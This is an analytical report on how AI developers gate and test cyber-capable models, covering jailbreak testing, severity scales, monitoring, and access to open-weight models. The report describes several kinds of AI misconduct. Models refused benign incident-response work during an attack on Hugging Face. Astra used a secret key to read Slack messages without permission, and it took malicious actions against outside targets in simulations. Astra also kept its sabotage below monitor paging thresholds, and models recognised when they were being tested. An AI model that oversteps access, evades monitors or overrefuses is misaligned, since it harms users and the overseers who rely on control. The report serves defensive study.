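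OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It is therefore giving some customers a model that can break into hardened systems and that it trained specifically for such work. OpenAI has since widened access, announcing at Amazon's re:Invent conference that eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service could use GPT-6 Cyber through Red, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna through Blue. A successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, was due soon.

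The Firefox results are good evidence that defenders benefit. Mozilla had already used several generations of frontier models to make the browser more secure, but OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them, some based on patches that the model proposed.

Government agencies report smaller successes. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how two EU cybersecurity bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, reviewed 27 software projects using models from OpenAI and others. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws they found and confirmed 95% of them. This accuracy matters because maintainers have to investigate false reports too. Poland's emergency response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in a router operating system. It then confirmed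 that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

These examples were chosen by OpenAI and its partners, so they don't show how often vetted users find something valuable. They also don't show how much special access helped, since an ordinary account might have been enough for some of the work. But real fixes are stronger evidence than completion rates, because a task can be completed without making anyone safer.

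### Defenders who get refused

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Forlini, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Anthropic's categories for Fable 5 list incident response as benign, so by that standard the refusals were mistakes. A trusted access program is little help to a company that only learns it needs access during an attack, unless the company can get approval within hours.

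Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were also meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Even vetted researchers complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier Red model, which completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI trained that model's successor to refuse less often.

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish some work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. He credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals. His company had early access, and OpenAI published his comments in its announcement, so he is not a neutral judge.

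OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. But the company said that releasing the same capabilities without adequate safeguards could make attackers more effective.

Some researchers think even Daybreak Blue is too restrictive. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports their complaint that the restrictions put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. AISI's results partly address this complaint, because those attackers are using models several months behind the best. But Hugging Face found that a weaker model is more useful than a stronger one that refuses to do the work.

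The complaint is most convincing for advanced offensive testing, which Daybreak Blue still mostly blocks. It is less convincing for finding and patching flaws, because Astra completed all of those tasks in OpenAI's test. But real work may be messier than the test, and one refusal halfway through a long investigation may prevent an agent from finishing it.

### Small organizations

A large bank can apply for trusted access and hire specialists to use it. JPMorgan Chase is using OpenAI's cyber models for red-teaming and penetration testing. The billing company may have only one engineer, who handles security along with everything else. Large searches for flaws are also expensive. The Vanguard USA, again citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's project to find and fix flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million.

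OpenAI responded in September 2026 with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and technical support for organizations that protect essential services. OpenAI lists local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers among those who can register for help. The company also set aside up to $25 million in credits for Amazon's cloud customers in essential services. At $50,000 per customer, that would cover at most 500.

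Many small companies are more likely to benefit through a security vendor. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how partners build the models into their own products and services. Companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can do this, so the billing company might get help from Daybreak without applying to OpenAI. That would depend on what its vendor chose to offer, and each vendor would give many more people a way to reach the model.

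Even with cheaper access, someone at the billing company still has to check the findings, test the patches and install them without breaking the payment system.

### Stolen accounts and approved users who go too far

An attacker who can't pass OpenAI's vetting may try to steal an account from someone who has passed it. Anthropic has caught attackers running campaigns on stolen API keys, and one group broke into a company partly to reach an unreleased Claude model. Wider access gives attackers more accounts to target.

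An experiment with a mock power plant suggests what someone with an account could do with a frontier model. Help Net Security quotes Rob T. Lee of the industrial security company Dragos, who says that the model distinguished the plant's industrial equipment from its office systems despite receiving almost no information about the network. He says it then found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's protective relays, which cut the power when something goes wrong.

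Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password alone is not enough. A hardware key doesn't necessarily protect an API key, which software uses without anyone logging in. OpenAI also allows access to Daybreak Red's high-risk tools only from approved network addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. This would stop a thief from using a stolen key on his own computer, but not from sending requests through the customer's network if he had broken into it.

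An approved user can still misuse the model. OpenAI can verify a penetration tester's identity, but it is much harder to verify that a server's owner has hired her to attack it. OpenAI requires users to make legal attestations and accept limits on what they may do, and it monitors their activity. These measures may deter someone who could lose their career, and they help investigators afterward, but an unauthorized job is hard to detect through monitoring because it looks the same as the many authorized ones.

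A vetted user's agent can also cause harm that the user never intended. To test for this, OpenAI gave models a difficult hacking task with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Cyber left that target alone in 99.93% of runs without extra safety instructions and in all runs with them. Business Today reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 94.49% of runs without the instructions, so it overstepped in about one run in 18.

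Prompt injection is another concern, because an agent that inspects hostile code or websites will read a lot of text written by attackers. A hijacked Red agent could do more damage than an ordinary one, since it has fewer safeguards against harmful actions. OpenAI advises customers to run these agents in a sandbox, without access to the open internet or sensitive production systems.

### Companies deciding who counts as a defender

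OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to assess how dangerous a model is, but The Next Web points out that the framework does not govern who gets access, which OpenAI decides itself. OpenAI declined to name the organizations with full access to Astra, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose them well. It also has a financial interest in approving customers. Forlini reports that OpenAI considers sales for defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue.

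Choosing who gets access can also be political. OpenAI restricts access in places it considers high-risk, and its approved users include NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and Ukraine's digital ministry. Participants in a NATO center's training exercise used Daybreak while building and deploying agents for cyber operations. A government outside this group might not regard all of these users as defenders.

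Letting the developer decide has practical advantages. It can see how an approved customer uses the model and withdraw access within minutes, which would be difficult for an outside licensing body. It also bears some of the blame if a customer uses its model in an attack. But these are better reasons for letting the developer enforce the rules than for letting it write them alone. A public body could set the criteria for approval and hear appeals from researchers the developer rejects, while the developer continued to monitor accounts and respond to misuse.

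## How do developers test whether the misuse safeguards hold?

Developers test their misuse safeguards by trying to break them, using staff, automated attackers and outside specialists. They need to know whether someone with an ordinary account could unlock a model's strongest cyber capabilities, which are meant only for vetted users. Before OpenAI released Astra, four private firms looked for serious jailbreaks and found none, but OpenAI's own search found new ones that it had to block. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 heavily, yet the US government restricted the model three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious that jailbreak was.

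### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks first

Suppose the thief wants a model's help with every stage of his attack on the billing company: finding a flaw in the payment server, writing an exploit, moving to the database and copying the card numbers without setting off an alarm. If his jailbreak works only on the first request, he needs a new one for each later stage, and every failed attempt may count against his account. A universal jailbreak would work for all the stages, and if he shared it, anyone who read about it could use it too.

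Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution, such as help with a simple bug. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. In an earlier account of its safeguards, Anthropic was most concerned about "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which get detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in a field.

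That definition includes accuracy because a jailbreak can get past a refusal and still produce a useless answer. The prompt may make the model play a role or write in a strange format, which can make its work worse. For example, it may give a confident answer containing an exploit that doesn't work.

OpenAI first measures a jailbreak's coverage gain, or whether it gets the model to do things that OpenAI's policies should block. If it does, OpenAI measures capability degradation, or how much skill the model loses while jailbroken. For cyber jailbreaks, testers start with part of ExploitBench and run the full benchmark on any jailbreak that passes this first screening. In OpenAI's capability tests, Astra earned full marks on all 41 of the benchmark's flaws. A jailbroken Astra that could still exploit 35 of them would have kept most of its skill, but if it could exploit only two, an attacker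 might do better with an older model that didn't need to be jailbroken.

Whether an exploit takes control of the program is less open to dispute than a judge's opinion of whether an answer sounds dangerous. But the test can understate the value of partial help. A jailbreak might get Astra to explain why the payment software crashes, and a skilled thief could then write the exploit himself.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

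In these tests, OpenAI attacked Astra together with the safeguards around it, whereas refusal scores measure the model alone. Some of the tests replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing. Many jailbreaks are years old and widely known. Kumari's *Explained* gives the example of Crescendo, a technique Microsoft described in 2024 in which a user starts with harmless questions and gradually moves toward a forbidden one. OpenAI found no material regressions in its replay, and none of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench.

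Systematic variations on established jailbreaks produced no successful exploits on the benchmark either.

OpenAI's automated search for new methods found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations, which it is still testing against new and adapted attacks. The system card doesn't give the number of these jailbreaks, how much of its skill Astra kept when jailbroken, or how often the mitigations work. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many gaps OpenAI closed or how serious they were.

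One measured part of the automated red-teaming took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or about 23 years on a single chip. The estimate covers running Astra but not the models that attacked it, so the full effort was larger. Computing time is a poor measure of how thorough a search was. OpenAI points out that efficient attackers such as GPT-Red find more with the same amount of computing, so an inefficient search could use 200,000 hours and find little.

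### What inside access adds

In much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming, the attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the policies its safeguards enforce. When a request for an exploit fails, a member of the public sees only a refusal and has to guess which part of the request caused it. An attacker who can read the reasoning may see which detail led to the refusal, then change it and try again.

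Jailbreaks are much easier to find when attackers can see why each attempt failed, so a method that OpenAI discovers in a day might take an outsider weeks. An unsuccessful search is also more reassuring, because if attackers with this information still can't find a jailbreak, people without it will probably struggle too.

The four private firms had less access than OpenAI's own red-teamers but more than the public. They attacked Astra through a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. They combined human experts with automated methods and knew OpenAI's policies and safeguards from testing earlier models. OpenAI asked them for the full record of each attack so it could reproduce and fix the problem. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for coverage gain and remaining capability.

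OpenAI may have found jailbreaks when the firms did not because it had more information about each failure and probably far more computing power. The firms may also have tested Astra after OpenAI had fixed some of the weaknesses. Another possibility is that the two searches used different standards. OpenAI says only that the jailbreaks it found gave help with exploit development, which might not have met the criteria it set for the firms. The firms' result suggests that serious jailbreaks were hard to find even for experienced teams with extra information, but it doesn't show that none existed at the time.

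An attacker may not need a jailbreak if the safeguards fail to recognize a request as harmful. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested Astra's safeguards on biology requests that it had sorted into ones the model should refuse and ones it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. About one in six of the requests SecureBio wanted refused still got a substantive answer, though those answers may differ greatly in how much they would help someone do harm, as SecureBio noted when it tested Sol.

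### Fable 5's release, suspension and return

In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the model in a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they report. AISI also made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test but didn't complete one.

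AISI's progress is more informative than the number of hours spent on the bounty. Twenty-five people working full time would put in 1,000 hours in a week, and attackers have much longer than that after a popular model is released. If AISI could make progress in a short test, a patient attacker might succeed with more time.

Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and claims that people had broken its safeguards soon followed. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that someone had already bypassed the guardrails meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. A commenter on his post credited Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker. At the end of June, Anthropic maintained that every jailbreak reported by then was minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

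By then, the government had acted on a report from Amazon that Fable 5 could be made to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

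Anthropic says the government issued the order because it learned of Amazon's report. CNAS adds that several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, and that the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. If CNAS's account is right, the government was responding to both the jailbreak and Anthropic's handling of it.

To find out how dangerous the reported technique was, Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the same results. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not unlocked any of the capabilities that make Mythos 5 unusually dangerous.

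This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report offered attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. A prompt that gets a request about an easy vulnerability past the classifiers might also work for a difficult one, where weaker models could not match Fable 5. Anthropic says its review with the government and Amazon found only routine defensive work, but the company had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. In late June, CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested.

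The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26. It lifted the export controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers considered both extremely strong.

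### Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale so that developers and governments could describe a jailbreak's seriousness in the same terms. Someone rating a jailbreak gives it a score on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can do the same | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
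| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many unrelated tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

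Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting language models. For example, a jailbreak could produce work that impresses a professional hacker but still require a language model expert to operate it.

The sum of the scores gives a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. A capability gain of zero ends the calculation, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 even if it is public and easy to use. If G, B, W and D are the scores in the order of the table, the rule is

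final level = 0 if G = 0, and final level ≥ level(G + B + W + D) otherwise

In the second part, raters can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. For example, they might raise it when the developer has no quick fix, or when an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another known weakness.

Anthropic also uses Log4Shell to illustrate the scale. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can. The jailbreak scores high on capability gain, but it scores zero on breadth if it works only on that vulnerability, and zero on discoverability if it took months to find and only a trusted researcher knows about it. The total score could then look modest even though the jailbreak exposes much of the internet to attack.

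Raters could correct this by raising the level, which the draft allows when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. An example is a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, such as Log4Shell in 2021.

A jailbreak that got the same answer from a model today would be rated CJS-0, because scanners already detect the flaw and the jailbreak would add no capability. At the other extreme, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a public prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks.

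By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score close to zero for capability gain because weaker models reproduced its results. A rater who thought the technique could unlock harder work would score it much higher. The floor prevents a developer from lowering a rating after the calculation, but not from choosing a low score for capability gain. The scale therefore clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but someone still has to decide who is right.

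In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar system called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two proposals strikingly alike. The Forum rates jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four axes, which resemble those of the other proposal. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards, so the score also reflects any skill the model loses when jailbroken. It gets the top score for scope if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without being redesigned.

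Under the framework, a jailbreak scores zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes enormous spending, special access or specialized infrastructure. The jailbreaks that OpenAI found in Astra would probably get that score, since OpenAI's red-teamers had both inside access and a lot of computing power. Version 1.0 of the framework was a draft open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advised against relying on it before then.

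### What a search that finds nothing can prove

OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Someone who agrees with them should still expect one to exist after a search that finds nothing, unless the search was very likely to find it. Let π be the probability, before the search, that a universal jailbreak exists, and let s be the chance that the search would find one if it did. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that one exists is

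π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

If π, the probability that the safeguards have a flaw, is 90% before a search that finds nothing, the result lowers it only to 82% when the search had a 50% chance of finding an existing flaw. If the search had a 90% chance, the probability falls to 47%. Lowering it to 10% requires a search with a nearly 99% chance of finding the flaw.

Running the same search on several models gives some idea of s, which nobody knows for a real search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organization FAR.AI in July 2026, reports that the same attacks on four frontier models found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the attacks work on some modern models, their failure against Fable 5 and Sol is evidence of better safeguards.

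But a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks has since come to light, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The article also describes the attacks that succeeded on two of four models as combinations of simple, public techniques. A search limited to such techniques can easily miss attacks that a more inventive person would find.

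An unsuccessful search for a jailbreak is better evidence of how much one would cost to find than of whether one exists. FAR.AI's researchers estimate that if Fable 5 or Sol has a universal jailbreak, finding it would cost more than $14,000. That would deter a teenager acting alone, but it is a small expense for an intelligence agency or a gang that expects to steal thousands of card numbers. If whoever finds the jailbreak publishes it, others can use it without paying for the search.

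Tests also have to account for attackers who keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. In November 2026, the chance for chemical misuse was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* confirms that these protections weaken under sustained pressure.

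OpenAI also runs a separate test in which persistent attackers target Astra without its surrounding safeguards. The attackers adjust their approach over several turns and get n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI had not used these attackers to train it.

Testing before release will miss some jailbreaks, so developers also need to learn quickly about the ones other people find. Anthropic has opened a program on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and promises to begin deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

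## What keeps these safeguards from scaling with longer tasks and stronger models?

Tests that worked for one model can be inadequate for a stronger one, and a monitor has more chances to stop legitimate work by mistake during a longer task. Developers can't test an agent on a week-long task thousands of times before release, and monitoring every action is expensive. Safeguards around a hosted model also don't apply to models that people download and run themselves. These problems have only partial solutions so far. For downloadable models, the main one is a few months in which defenders can prepare.

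### Tests that models have outgrown

OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", from Astra's system card because they were saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests no longer showed which model was better. A newer test of direct injection is already saturated too, since Astra resisted 99.99% of the attacks. OpenAI also retired two tests that it had used to decide whether a model's hacking ability was High.

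Stronger models can also spoil a test by noticing things its designers overlooked. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some versions of Astra from partway through training worked out from the name of a setting in the test environment that only one would. OpenAI is retiring that test too.

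Replacement tests take a long time to build, and models may soon solve them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no planted route for an attacker. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

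The result doesn't show that either model can break into any well-defended company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Still, AISI can no longer use the network to tell whether OpenAI's next model is a better hacker than the one it tested.

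Tests built on real software are easier to renew, because researchers keep finding new flaws in it. OpenAI has already refreshed ExploitBench once with newly disclosed flaws, and could do so again for each release. For harmful requests in general, OpenAI builds tests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, so each new set starts out difficult. But changing the tests means that scores from different years are no longer comparable. OpenAI can show that Astra does better than Sol on the current test, but it is harder to show how much its models have improved since 2024.

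Developers also have reason to keep running old tests, because a new model can be worse than its predecessor. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted what they refuse.

### Why nobody can test a week of work thousands of times

To be 95% confident that its agent does serious harm in fewer than one task in 1,000, a developer needs to run about 3,000 test tasks without a failure. That is easy when each task is a single prompt, but 3,000 week-long tasks would take 58 years to run one after another. The developer would have to run them in parallel and repeat them after any important change to the model.

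Building realistic tests and checking the results are bigger obstacles than the cost of running the model. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's new network took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so 3,000 such runs would cost about $1.3 million, which a leading developer could afford. But those runs would cover only one scenario, which took five months to build, and people or other models would have to check 3,000 trajectories that each cover nearly two days of work. To simulate a realistic week, testers would also have to imitate colleagues who change their minds and customers who send new bug reports.

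Long tests therefore tend to have few runs. Twelve successful attacks are enough to show that a model has an ability, but a test with no failures in twelve runs is poor evidence of safety, because the true failure rate could still be 22%.

### Replaying real work

A developer can avoid much of this cost by starting a test near the end of a past task. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. For Astra, it used 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to Codex. It kept each conversation up to the agent's final turn and had Astra take that turn in place of the original model. A language model imitated the tools' responses, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace to make the imitations more accurate. OpenAI did the same with Sol, then had its monitor rate both models' behavior.

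The method tests how a model behaves late in a task without running the hours before it. It also covers a far wider range of work than a team of testers could invent.

OpenAI concentrated on severity 3 actions, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at this level and Sol received 73. In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without clear permission. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though it had fewer flags in total.

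OpenAI describes the overall rate as very low. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in every 1,600 tasks, so a company running 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six of them to be flagged.

The simulation is a limited substitute for long tests. Astra took over only for the final turn, so OpenAI couldn't see mistakes that Astra would have made early in a task and then built on. The tasks also came from employees doing ordinary work, so they reveal unauthorized actions but don't test how Astra responds to malicious users or to instructions hidden in a bug report. A developer could add injections to the replayed files, though that would make the material less natural. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use.

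Another problem is that OpenAI identified misbehavior by judging the model's written reasoning. A model that writes down less could be flagged less often without behaving any better.

### Models that recognize a test

A simulation is a fair test only if the model behaves as it would in real use. To check how realistic its simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of trajectories, one original and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the simulation was fairly convincing.

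Even so, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

The problem is much larger in more artificial tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card passages thezvi quotes.

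Bad behavior in a test still matters when the model suspects it is being tested. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have behaved better in a real one. But AISI points out that in actual security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped.

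### How false stops accumulate

Since tests before release can't cover a week of work, developers also monitor agents on the job. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of steps. The probability that at least one hostile input succeeds grows with the number of attempts, and false stops compound in the same way:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 39%

The table gives the share of harmless tasks that the monitor would interrupt at least once if its mistakes were independent. For 500-step tasks, that share is about 39%.

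| False stops per step | 50-step task | 500-step task | 5,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

When tasks become ten times longer, the monitor has to make a tenth as many mistakes per step to keep the number of interruptions per task the same.

In practice, mistakes cluster in certain tasks. A billing agent that opens a bug report containing exploit code may be stopped repeatedly, while an agent that formats invoices may never be stopped. This means fewer tasks are interrupted than the table suggests, but most interruptions affect the same users, many of whom are likely to be security staff.

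In its announcement before Astra's release, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and promised to keep adjusting them. The announcement gives no figure for how often they interrupt work. OpenAI also wants future models to be aligned well enough that they never trigger the monitor for unauthorized actions. Better alignment would reduce justified stops, but a perfectly behaved agent could still set off a false alarm.

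The most promising remedy is again a second check. If a monitor wrongly flagged one step in 1,000 and the second check cleared 99% of those false alarms, the monitor would interrupt about 0.5% of 500-step tasks. Developers can also reserve the strongest response for the worst cases. OpenAI's internal monitoring system assigns each problem a priority and pages the security team only for those with the highest priority.

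However, a more selective monitor is easier to evade. In OpenAI's test of hidden code sabotage, a monitor that had the full trajectory and was tuned to minimize misses, even if that meant more false alarms, caught almost everything. Against the production system, Astra sometimes kept its actions below the priority level that would page the security team. OpenAI expects to make the priorities more accurate, which would ease the tradeoff between catching attacks and limiting false alarms but is unlikely to remove it.

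### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all tool use by Astra's outside users "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings.

Long tasks are harder to monitor because the amount of rereading grows much faster than the task. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the trajectory is 500,000 tokens long after 500 steps. A monitor that reread everything after each step would process about 125 million tokens, or 250 times the length of the trajectory. If the task were ten times longer, the monitor would have to read about 100 times as much.

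Developers can reduce this computation by saving and reusing earlier results, or by using a lightweight classifier to decide which steps need closer review. They can also review the agent's work less often. A full review every 50 steps would require only 2.75 million tokens in the example, but the billing agent could send out the company's access keys at step 51 and work for another 49 steps before the next review.

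A monitor that is too weak won't understand what the agent is doing. To test how well monitors can follow Astra's behavior, OpenAI used Sol, its previous flagship, as the monitor at a high reasoning setting. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is generally less informative to monitors than Sol's was.

Monitoring a long task also requires a record of what the agent did earlier, which is one reason for rules such as Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement.

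Such rules can conflict with promises a customer has already made. Suppose the billing company's contracts require it to delete payment records as soon as each job ends, including copies held by suppliers. The company would have to renegotiate the contracts, keep the agent away from those records, or choose a model with weaker monitoring.

As a compromise, the developer could scan everything automatically and keep only the passages that look suspicious. This would protect most customers' data, but it would also delete the harmless-looking steps that could reveal a harmful plan when put together. There is no obvious way to fully protect customers' data and also keep everything needed to detect such plans.

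### Models that anyone can download

A customer who can't accept monitoring can use an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. The billing company could run it on its own servers and send nothing to the developer. The thief could do the same, and nobody would see his requests or be able to suspend his account.

An open model's training may make it refuse some requests, but people who host the model themselves can often remove that training. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open models. But it added that people who host such a model can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. They may not need to, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according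 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

How much this matters depends on what the downloadable models can do. In July 2026, AISI estimated that they lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, based on tests of two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older and V4-Pro matched one five months older. The seven-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated network where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks to test on.

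The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

A newer estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is similar. It uses an index of cyber ability from the research organization Epoch AI, on which the best open model, GLM-5.3, scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The two estimates use different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show that the gap has grown since July.

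A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what the models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, so an attacker with a downloadable model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which is running any code the attacker wants. The strongest closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

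### What follows from a lag of half a year

One could argue that there is little point in restricting a hosted model if attackers can download an equally good one six months later. The restrictions would then mostly burden honest users, who face refusals, monitoring and data retention that attackers avoid by using the downloaded model.

AISI instead regards the gap as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. This seems right for large software makers such as Mozilla, which can fix a browser flaw and send the update to everyone. It is less convincing for the billing company, whose only engineer may take more than six months to install a patch.

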